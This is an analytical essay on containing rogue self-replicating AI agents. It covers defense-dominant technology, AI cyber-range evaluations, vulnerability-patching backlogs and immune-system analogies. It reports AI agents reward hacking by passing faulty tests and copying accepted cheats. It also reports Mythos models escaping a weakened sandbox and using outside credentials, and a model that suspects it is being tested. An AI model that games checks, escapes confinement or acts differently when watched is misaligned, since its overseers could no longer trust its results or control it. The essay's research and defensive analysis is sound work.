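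The whistleblowers sent in bug reports, proposed repairs and posted public protests, and one went on strike. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was reading the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalize whoever submitted it. Integrity was fairly common in this group, but it achieved very little without enforcement. The study therefore gives at least as much reason to have police as to be wary of them.

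A single run shows that restraint can break down this way, and how quickly, but not how often. Another run might have produced very different proportions, or no cheating at all, and agents built on other models might have behaved differently. The 27 minutes also depended on a library that automatically published every successful trick. Unlike rogue replicators, the cheats in the experiment did not multiply, so their number could rise only if others joined them. Rogue replicators would become a larger share of the population even if nobody followed their example. But copying without limit requires machines to run the copies, and these are far harder to obtain than a borrowed trick.

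Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested the spread of cheating in 17 controlled experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the rules forbade. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Only 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

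Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat that the system had accepted. In one comparison, 96 percent copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did so when one added line said an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the example had no label, and 82 percent did when the system had accepted it.

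Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may serve as permission to other agents, or may simply show them how to cheat. Only the permission explanation would carry over to self-replication, because a restrained replicator already knows how to copy itself. Most agents imitated even a cheat labeled "rejected", which suggests that part of the effect came from learning the method. The results therefore probably exaggerate how quickly limits on self-replication would collapse.

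The permission effect could still be a problem for the police themselves. Members would see some agents copying freely with official approval, and might conclude that the limits weren't serious. Vaid did not test such exemptions, and a clear public reason for them might prevent the effect.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbors. On one problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists bad examples in one setting may copy them in another.

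## Would defense-dominant technology make a large police unnecessary?

If everyone's property were easy to protect, a restrained majority might need very few police, and nobody would have much to fear from them. Several writers hope for such a world, in which many independent parties limit their own growth and none has to rule the rest. They rely on defense dominance, which would help the majority keep what it owns but also help a rogue keep what it had already taken.

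### From active shields to verified defenses

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that no fixed wall would stop large-scale, organized malice. He proposed active shields, automated defenses that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight germs. He admitted that attackers would have a head start, because a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it. To gain time, he wanted the first builders of molecular machinery to release only versions that could not copy themselves freely. Researchers could test dangerous designs inside tiny sealed laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone broke in.

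Drexler thought the shields could win because defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. Living things have held off germs this way for a billion years, though with many failures. Anders Sandberg, quoted in the 1997 mailing-list message *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, agreed that shields were feasible but doubted they would be perfect. He pointed out that immune systems use a lot of energy.

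A shield might reassure rivals. Drexler imagined a system in space that would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's. No general would give it daily orders, and it would protect each side from the other as a mountain range does. Inspectors from several countries could examine its design, components and production.

The rest of Drexler's plan was much less distributed. He expected one "leading force" to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time and probably use it to stop rivals from catching up. He doubted that a balance of power would be stable, because falling a single day behind might be fatal. With rivals held back, the shields would face only attackers who had secretly gathered resources inside protected territory. He wanted replicators to build enough hardware to give the shields overwhelming strength. This first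 active shield was therefore a large police force with an enormous surge capacity, and its safety depended on the institutions controlling it.

Others disagreed about whether such a shield was wise. An article in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal" and recommended settling other worlds as the surest path to survival. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, however, the inventor Ray Kurzweil worried that people were giving up self-copying machines for largely political reasons and would still need them to defend against malicious ones.

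In later work, Drexler focused more on why anyone would attack. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, considered what would happen if AI and automation multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold. Suppose two parties each own half of everything and value resources logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to them. If total wealth grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other is left with less than a third of what it had. With the same split after thousandfold growth, the party with the smaller share still becomes 200 times richer.

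The greedy party also gains little. An equal share would make it 1,000 times richer, while 90 percent would make it 1,800 times richer. On a logarithmic scale, the larger share is worth only about 8.5 percent more. If a failed grab would leave it with what it started with, it should try only if its chance of success is more than 92 percent.

This is a good argument about states and companies, but a weaker one about rogues. An agent that valued every unit of resources equally would make the same attempt if it had a 56 percent chance of success. Locust-like agents would probably be at least as willing to gamble, so abundance would reduce the number of attackers without removing the most dangerous ones.

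Even for ordinary states, abundance does not quite remove the incentive to dominate. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) gives illustrative payoffs for two great powers. If both settle for defense, each gets 95. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try, each faces a gamble between winning and losing 100. A state therefore does slightly better by trying to dominate when its rival settles for defense, and much better by trying when its rival also tries. But a modest defense would change the first choice. If an attempt to dominate a peaceful rival had a 3 percent chance of ending in a loss of 100, its average payoff would fall to 94, below the 95 from settling for defense.

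Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, calls the concept of defense-dominant technologies misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders build on roughly the same scale. He argues that with advanced AI, states could agree to build defenses in massive quantities and verify that nobody was building an offensive force to match. A country with thirty defensive drones for every attacking drone would be safe even if it took three to stop each attacker. He calls the result defensive stability.

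The states would have to check one another's forces without exposing all their secrets. Drexler's solution is structured transparency, rules and software that release some information and withhold the rest. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools such as automatic redaction, limits on the number and type of questions, fixed periods of access, and permissions that several parties must grant together. AI could search the data for suspicious patterns, and agreed rules would determine what it reported. For example, an inspector might learn that a neighbor's data center had run no police agents that month, but not what it had run instead.

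*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) applied the same approach inside a country, where it might find bioterrorists or rogue AI without mass surveillance. Drexler acknowledged that computing demands, reliability and trust would all be difficult.

The *Framework* synthesizes two years of Drexler's articles and adds a reason to expect fewer rogues. Drexler thinks people can get superintelligent-level work from AI systems that do limited tasks and check one another's results, without building agents that pursue open-ended goals of their own. He accepts that somebody may build such agents anyway. If he is right, the police would have less to do, but their number would still depend on the worst rogue they might face.

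### Many powers instead of one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more decentralized approach, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up the technologies that protect them, rather than every technology, and to avoid handing control to a central authority. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization and democracy, according to imToken, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets.

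Buterin spoke at a one-day meeting whose subjects included defense against biological threats, decentralized AI, and ways for the public to work out what is true (Buterin, 2024, *The d/acc Vision*). CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* reports that, a year after the original essay, he again urged caution about AI and recommended defensive technology over central control.

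In his latest statement, Buterin applies d/acc to the combination of AI and blockchains. According to bitbank's *Vitalik氏、AI共生時代のイーサリアム構想を更新*, he favors privacy, decentralization and good governance over disorderly acceleration. His proposals include economic coordination between AI agents, verification of computer code, and more efficient prediction markets. Better code would remove many of the security flaws a rogue could use to spread, but these measures would do little to remove a rogue from machines it already controlled.

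The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler helped found, published a related proposal, *Gaming the Future*. Under this proposal, safety would come from many powers checking one another rather than from one guardian that everyone has to trust. Drexler had already suggested in *Engines of Creation* that people could use intelligent machines to check and balance other machines, much as a constitution divides power between branches of government.

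Dividing the police makes them less frightening. In the earlier model, a rogue that doubled every two days required about 3,550 police units after a 20-day delay. If ninety-nine members share the work equally, each needs only about 36, and no member can conquer the others alone. But the total is the same, and a coalition of fifty members would still command about 1,800 units. The members also have to trust one another to send their police when a rogue appears on someone else's territory.

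### Attack may gain first and defense later

All these plans need defense to be affordable on a large scale, but many people think technology increasingly favors offense. CWPS (2025) argues on its blog that cheap drones and AI have already made offense dominant. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that this balance will be massively upset to predictions that declining oil production would destroy civilization. People might respond to cheaper attacks by investing in defense, as they responded to expensive oil by finding more of it. But they may not have time to do this if a rogue replicator doubles every two days.

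The historical evidence is hard to interpret. Deaths from war show no long-run trend, and some people have taken this as a sign that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes. But *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. A weapon that makes attack very easy might cause few deaths because everyone is afraid to use it, as has happened with nuclear weapons since 1945.

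The balance can also change when both sides simply do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled attackers and defenders looking for unknown flaws in the same software. The defenders patch every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and they miss. Suppose there are N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders find D. On average, the attacker is left with

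A · (N − D)/N

usable flaws. Let N be 10. If each side finds two flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. Further effort on both sides then helps the defenders. When each side finds nine flaws, the attacker can expect only 0.9, and when both find all ten, it has none.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. Small armies leave gaps in the front line where an attacker can concentrate its forces. Germany exploited a similar gap in 1940 by attacking around the Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications, which did not cover the Belgian border. As armies grow, they eventually fill the gaps, and defenders then benefit from fighting behind cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a similar shift toward defense might occur with drone swarms, but probably not with missile defense.

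The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. In practice, programmers keep adding them, so defenders have to find most of the flaws faster than new ones appear. A large majority might manage this because it can put far more resources into the search than a rogue can. If defenders find nine of the ten flaws and the rogue finds two, the rogue will have only 0.2 usable flaws on average.

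The rogue can also benefit from this advantage. Suppose it has taken some machines and replaced their software with its own, which also has ten flaws. If the rogue finds and patches all ten, the majority has none to exploit, even if it spends a thousand times as much.

Partial progress toward defense dominance may also be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defense has a large advantage, because light armament is then enough to keep the peace. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy armament and wars are still large when they occur. A majority that reduced attack's advantage only to a moderate level might therefore need larger police forces than before, although a rogue that cannot be deterred does not fit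 the model well.

### Holding, watching and clearing

"Defense dominance" can mean three things for a majority that faces a rogue. The first is easy holding, where owners can protect what they have with a small fraction of the resources an attacker would need to take it. The second is easy watching, where the majority can find a rogue early with little effort. The third is easy clearing, where the majority can remove a rogue from whatever it holds with fewer resources than the rogue uses to stay there.

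Drexler's shields are meant to provide watching, holding and clearing, while structured transparency is mainly a way to make watching acceptable. But "defense dominance" usually means that holding takes few resources, and this tends to make clearing harder, because an entrenched rogue is also a defender, with its own prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles.

Suppose overcoming one unit of defense takes h units of attacking force. A rogue controls a fraction f of all resources and spends a tenth of that on defense. To remove it by force, the majority needs to spend h · f/10 of all resources. The table shows this amount as a share of the majority's own resources.

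| Rogue's share of all resources | Force needed if h = 10 | Force needed if h = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 53 percent |
| 9.1 percent | 10 percent | 100 percent |

If defense becomes ten times more effective, removing a rogue takes ten times the resources. When h is 100, a rogue with one eleventh of all resources is impossible to remove even if the majority uses everything it owns. More effective defense therefore strengthens the premise that containment takes force matched to the rogue's size, at least for rogues that have had time to establish defenses.

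The majority has some ways around this. A rogue that wants to grow must capture resources in working order, but the police can destroy whatever the rogue holds. If destroying things is much easier than capturing them, clearing out a rogue can be easy even when defending territory is too, though a rogue that turned to destruction would have the same advantage. The majority can also cut off supplies. A rogue in a data center needs electricity, and easy defense helps the majority guard the power station. The majority can then besiege the rogue without a large force, but a siege wouldn't work against machines that got their energy from sunlight and their materials from rock.

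The strongest reply is that the majority should never let a rogue reach this stage. Even when h is 100, removing a rogue that controls 0.01 percent of all resources takes only a thousandth of the majority's resources. If the rogue doubles every two days, it needs about 20 days to grow from that share to one eleventh. A small standing force would be enough if somebody noticed the rogue in time and could reach it.

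In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler writes that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and stops anyone from making a pandemic organism. He concedes that this capacity to intervene immediately suggests dystopian prospects, and says that governing transparency and power will itself require advanced AI.

The claim is plausible, but "properly positioned" means the monitors must already be wherever a rogue might start. They must also be very accurate. If monitors checked ten million machines each day and wrongly flagged one in a million, they would produce ten false alarms daily. Structured transparency could hide innocent owners' data from investigators, but somebody would still need permission to enter a machine when an alarm was real.

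### Resources that nobody guards

If some resources are undefended, a rogue replicator can use them to grow without attacking anyone, so defense-dominant technology would not slow that growth.

Suppose the majority owns 100 units of resources and another 900 are unclaimed. A rogue starts with one of the unclaimed units and eventually takes all 900. If h is 10, the majority must spend 90 of its 100 units on defense to resist an attack with everything the rogue has. If h is 100, it needs to spend only nine. Either way, the rogue still holds nine tenths of all resources, and if h is 10, the majority also has only 10 units left for the purposes it was trying to protect.

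The majority could keep rogues from taking unclaimed resources by claiming everything first. On Earth, nearly every computer already has an owner, but many owners don't guard them, so a rogue could take them about as easily as if they were unclaimed. Patches and secure software would protect these computers without expanding anyone's territory, although a rogue with money could still rent machines legally.

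In space, most resources are unclaimed and far from anyone who might guard them. Drexler noted in *Engines of Creation* that if settlers move outward at a steady speed, the territory they open up grows with the cube of time. Exponential population growth eventually outpaces this, and he estimated that, if unchecked, it would exhaust the available resources within one or two thousand years. He thought only highly organized and stable societies could restrain competition well enough to avoid spreading at nearly the speed of light.

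The commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defense dominance in space at about 80 percent, arguing that distances are so great that whoever reaches a place first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker sends far more. But the commenter added that the most efficient giant structures may be unable to dodge incoming projectiles, so their owners might have to give up efficiency for safety.

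The estimate covers attempts to take resources, but not every way to destroy them. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that agents in our universe could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. No one would gain resources by triggering it, but an agent might still threaten to, and walls would not stop the decay.

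The commenter's figure of 20 percent for the value lost to unchecked locusts assumes that they take nearly everything if defense fails and very little if it succeeds. But even where defense dominates, locusts could take territory by getting there first, and an agent that does nothing but expand would presumably be good at that. If they claimed a tenth of all territory in those worlds, the expected loss would rise to 28 percent, and if they claimed half, it would rise to 60 percent.

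When territory is easy to hold, even peaceful societies therefore have a reason to expand quickly, since nobody can easily take back what a rogue has reached. A restrained majority could send out small guard posts and leave the territory around them unused. This would respect limits on consumption, but sending guards to millions of star systems would probably require probes that copy themselves. That fleet could take over the galaxy, even though the majority would have avoided a large police force at home.

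The majority might instead accept a small rogue. If the majority has claimed and guarded everything else, a rogue with 1 percent of all resources has nowhere to expand, and trying to remove it may be more dangerous than leaving it alone. This is probably the strongest argument for a distributed order without a large police force. But it holds only if the rogue has no easy way to cause damage beyond its borders, such as an engineered disease. The majority would also have to maintain its defenses for as long as the rogue existed, since the rogue could wait for a single mistake and exploit it.

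### How would neighbors know that it was a shield?

A majority that chose walls over police would still have to build and guard them on a large scale, and its neighbors would have to believe it was building only walls. Many defensive systems can also attack. Drexler acknowledged in 1986 that almost any space weapon able to destroy attacking missiles could also destroy an opponent's defenses or impose a blockade. His own system avoided this only because it would ignore anything smaller than a massive launch. A rogue replicator starts small, so police would need shields that respond to small targets, and these would be much harder to present as harmless.

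Better verification would help even where attack still took fewer resources than defense. Suppose protecting against one unit of attacking force takes three units of defense. A society that could prove its three units were only defensive could build them without alarming anyone, and a majority with far more resources than any rogue could easily supply the extra units. Drexler argues that AI could improve distinguishability, Jervis's term for how easily defensive forces can be told from offensive ones, enough to move states from the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds to the most stable. Some types of attack may still take so few resources that the majority couldn't build enough defense to stop them, and for those it would have to restrict the technology itself.

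Some of the tools may arrive fairly soon. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries, receiving secrets from several parties and revealing only what those parties had agreed to share. For example, two societies could compare the sizes of their reserves without revealing where they kept them.

But inspecting finished shields doesn't show what else a society could quickly build. Drexler's defensive stability depends on AI and industry that can design and produce almost anything quickly, and he expects companies that built weapons during the arms race to make defenses afterwards. He considers this an advantage because it gives the companies a reason to support the change, but they could also switch back to making weapons.

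## Has AI favored defenders in computer security so far?

Computer security is the one field where people can already check whether technology is starting to favor defense, because attackers and defenders there both use advanced AI. By December 2026, AI had made security flaws much easier to find. This helps whoever acts on a flaw first, and defenders have been slow. They have used AI to find more than a hundred thousand flaws but have fixed fewer than one in ten. The best models can now take over a hardened test network, though one without security staff.

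### Attacks on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

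A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which focuses on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed that range.

AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

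AISI doesn't know whether progress has sped up again, partly because the test has become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, none takes longer than 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

The ranges lack much of what protects a real company. The model starts with access inside the network, no defenders respond to the attack, and triggering an alert has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

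AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

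Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, an important Windows protection didn't work in the simulation, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and says larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

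Zero Energy is therefore a severe test of how well a network resists intruders when no one is watching for them or removing them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An alert security team might have stopped many of those runs, but a company without one would have had little chance of doing so.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws a similar conclusion. He says the test does not prove that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

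### Many flaws found, few fixed

The largest defensive effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to secure critical software before attackers could use models like its Mythos Preview against it. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and some 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work.

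Several counts show how large the backlog is:

| Flaws counted | Number | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic to open-source projects, to May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6 percent |
| Found by partners and by Anthropic's own scanning, to October | about 135,000 | more than 9,300 | 7 percent |
| Findings in Anthropic's public ledger, to November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6 percent |

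The May count comes from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), the October count from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and the November count from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The October count relies on a survey of only 33 organizations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. The November count covers open-source software, which anyone may use and small teams or volunteers often maintain. It includes duplicates and possibly some false findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But even out of just the roughly 5,500 verified flaws Anthropic had counted from its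 own scanning by October, 217 fixes would be only about 4 percent.

The security expert Bruce Schneier also complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Withholding some details is reasonable, since a list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker. But without those details, outsiders can't tell whether fixes are missing because repairs are slow, reports are poor or records are incomplete.

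Some of the delay is due to a lack of people. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they would have time to design patches, according to a press report reposted on longform.social.

Slow patching removes most of the advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe found for defenders when both sides search harder for flaws. Their model assumes that defenders patch every flaw they find. If defenders instead find 90 percent of a program's flaws but patch only 7 percent of those, they remove about 6 percent of all the flaws, and an attacker can still use about 94 percent of the flaws it finds.

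Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had a better experience. One of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, said that each round of work with Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find," as would happen if defenders were running out of flaws to fix. But he also said that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). So even a well-maintained program can contain many flaws that only the next model will find.

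### What attackers exploit

Attackers are known to have exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic's models discovered. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. One possible reason is that attackers still have plenty of older flaws to use.

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers used familiar weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't. Among large organizations, 88 percent of the incidents in the NCSC's annual report began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of genuine accounts (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*).

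Industrial sites have similar problems. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, 44 percent of respondents named devices reachable from the Internet as a way in for attackers, up from 33 percent in 2025. Many of these devices had never been properly secured. Only 18 percent of respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). A survey can't establish how many attacks used AI, but this one suggests that many operators doubt they would notice one.

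This is mixed news for habitat denial. Ordinary maintenance would have prevented many of these attacks, and it doesn't require the capacity to attack anyone. But owners often didn't do it, even though they had years to.

The response delay includes the time owners take to install a patch. Haigh advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. In Palisade's worst-case projection, a rogue replicator would have about 110 copies after six hours, few enough that blocking its way in could still protect most machines.

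Some older systems cannot be patched, and Haigh advises owners to replace or disconnect them. Alex Hornberger of the US Defense Information Systems Agency says he can't protect everything, and he wants agencies to focus more on limiting the damage after a break-in, for example by dividing networks into small, separate parts (MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*). A rogue that captured one part of a divided network would have fewer machines to spread to.

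Encryption has long been the best example of defense dominance in computing, because scrambling a message takes far less computing power than breaking the code. Even this advantage may not be permanent. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency called discoveries by leading AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. Stronger encryption might restore the advantage, but owners would have to install it everywhere, just as they have to install patches.

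### Giving defenders the strongest models first

AI companies have tried to help defenders by giving them the strongest models first. Anthropic gave twelve large technology partners access to Mythos Preview and later extended it to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

In October 2026, Anthropic reorganized this access into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The Defense tier covers work such as investigating break-ins and analyzing malicious software. The Red Team tier adds authorized test attacks and is open only to organizations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government jointly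 vet this group's members.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model to approved users as Claude Mythos 5.2 and to the public, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2. If someone asks Fable for help with a high-risk cybersecurity task, its filters block the request and an older model answers instead.

OpenAI was planning tiered access for security professionals by December 2025, according to IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI said it would widen access and relax these safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

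Such programs give defenders a head start, but it may be short. AISI found that an open-weight (freely downloadable) model trailed the best restricted models by four to seven months in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to be released during 2027.

Repairs take much longer than that. Glasswing's partners and Anthropic released about 9,300 patches in roughly six months. If each patch fixes one flaw, fixing the rest of the 135,000 at that pace would take nearly seven more years. Fixing only the 33,000 flaws rated high or critical would take about 21 months from the start.

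### Does protection require the dangerous capability?

One argument that protection requires a dangerous capability is that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Finding flaws takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair or exploit them, and only filters and a list of approved customers separate the two uses. Whoever controls these restrictions could remove them. A rival may therefore see a company's defensive program as a reserve of attackers and build its own.

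Defenders may also need to match the attacker's level of capability. The technology writer Drew Breunig argued that if a model keeps finding flaws as long as someone pays for more searches, defenders must spend more on finding them than attackers spend on exploiting them (Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). This resembles the premise that containing a rogue replicator takes force matched to its size.

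But defenders can share the work. If a thousand companies use the same program and each pays $1,000 to search it, together they outspend an attacker with half a million dollars, and a single set of patches protects them all.

The models themselves might also misuse their skill. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave differently in real use.

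The opposite view is that companies can restrict access to the dangerous model and release only its harmless results. A few supervised copies in a data center can search for flaws, and everyone else receives only the patches, which protect a machine without giving its owner any power over other machines. Most of the majority would never need to hold the capability.

Confinement makes some defensive work harder. During the Hugging Face incident, commercial models' filters blocked the company's investigators. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) calls this a general problem for security teams, whose opponents face no such limits. Bianco has an interest in the matter because he works for Cisco Talos, a commercial security group, but the Hugging Face case is a real example. Vetting helps only companies that have passed it before an emergency.

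The evidence so far suggests that confinement can limit who holds the capability for several months. It doesn't show that companies can permanently limit what people use it for, since open models soon catch up. When defenders fix only 7 percent of the flaws they find, a more powerful model mostly adds to the backlog. They would gain more from faster verification and repair, since a lack of attacking skill hasn't been their main limitation.

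That could change if repairs caught up. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found. Defenders who had fixed everything a weaker model could find would still be exposed to an attacker with a stronger one, so they would have good reason to want the stronger model first.

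## Can surge capacity be built so that it cannot be turned to expansion?

Designers can probably build a police force that cannot multiply without its owner's help, but it is much harder to build one that the owner cannot use for expansion. The nearest thing to a working example is the immune system, in which police cells multiply on demand inside a body whose other cells mostly limit their own growth. It keeps people alive for decades, but it also makes about 5% of them ill, and perhaps as many as 10%.

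### How the body releases its police

T cells are white blood cells, and some of them kill infected cells. Each T cell carries receptors of a single design, which varies enormously from cell to cell. When a virus arrives, only the few T cells whose receptors fit a fragment of it respond. The T cells that multiply against one virus are of little use against most other targets, which limits the harm they can do.

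A T cell rarely multiplies just because it recognizes a fragment. The cell displaying the fragment must also supply a second signal, mainly through a receptor on the T cell called CD28. A T cell that gets only the first signal may become unresponsive, as *Co-stimulatory signal deficiency impairs cytotoxic T lymphocyte function in tumor immune evasion* explains. This protects healthy tissue, because a T cell that recognizes it by mistake usually gets no second signal.

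In a 2006 trial, the drug TGN1412 supplied the go-ahead artificially. It stimulated CD28 so strongly that T cells needed hardly any recognition signal. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, six healthy volunteers received it at about the same time, and within 16 hours all six were in intensive care with a life-threatening immune reaction. They all survived.

T cells multiply quickly once both signals arrive. Pyo, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*, followed ten volunteers deliberately infected with a measured dose of the virus that causes COVID-19. The T cell families that responded doubled about every eight hours and peaked nine and a half days after infection. At its peak, an average family made up about one in 4,000 of a person's T cells, and the largest about one in 200. In mice, fewer than 1,000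 suitable cells can produce more than 10 million, according to *Stochastic Inheritance of Division and Death Times*.

Several mechanisms limit the surge in T cells. One may be a preset limit on division. The mathematical model that Pyo and colleagues use assumes that the strength of a T cell's first contact with the virus determines how long its descendants keep dividing. Active T cells also carry inhibitory receptors. According to *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor-Associated Cutaneous Adverse Events*, one of these, CTLA-4, competes with CD28 for the molecules that provide the second signal, and another, PD-1, weakens the recognition signal inside the cell.

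Regulatory T cells are a separate group that suppresses other immune cells. *An education in tolerance* (Liston, 2025) recounts that without them, the immune system fatally attacks the body's own tissues. In *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice*, Gogishvili, Langenhorst and colleagues (2009) gave mice a drug that worked like TGN1412. The mice stayed well unless the researchers had first removed their regulatory cells. These cells needed a growth signal that ordinary T cells release when activated, so a larger surge also led to stronger suppression. The human trial of TGN1412 is a reason not to assume that a safeguard that works in mice will work in people.

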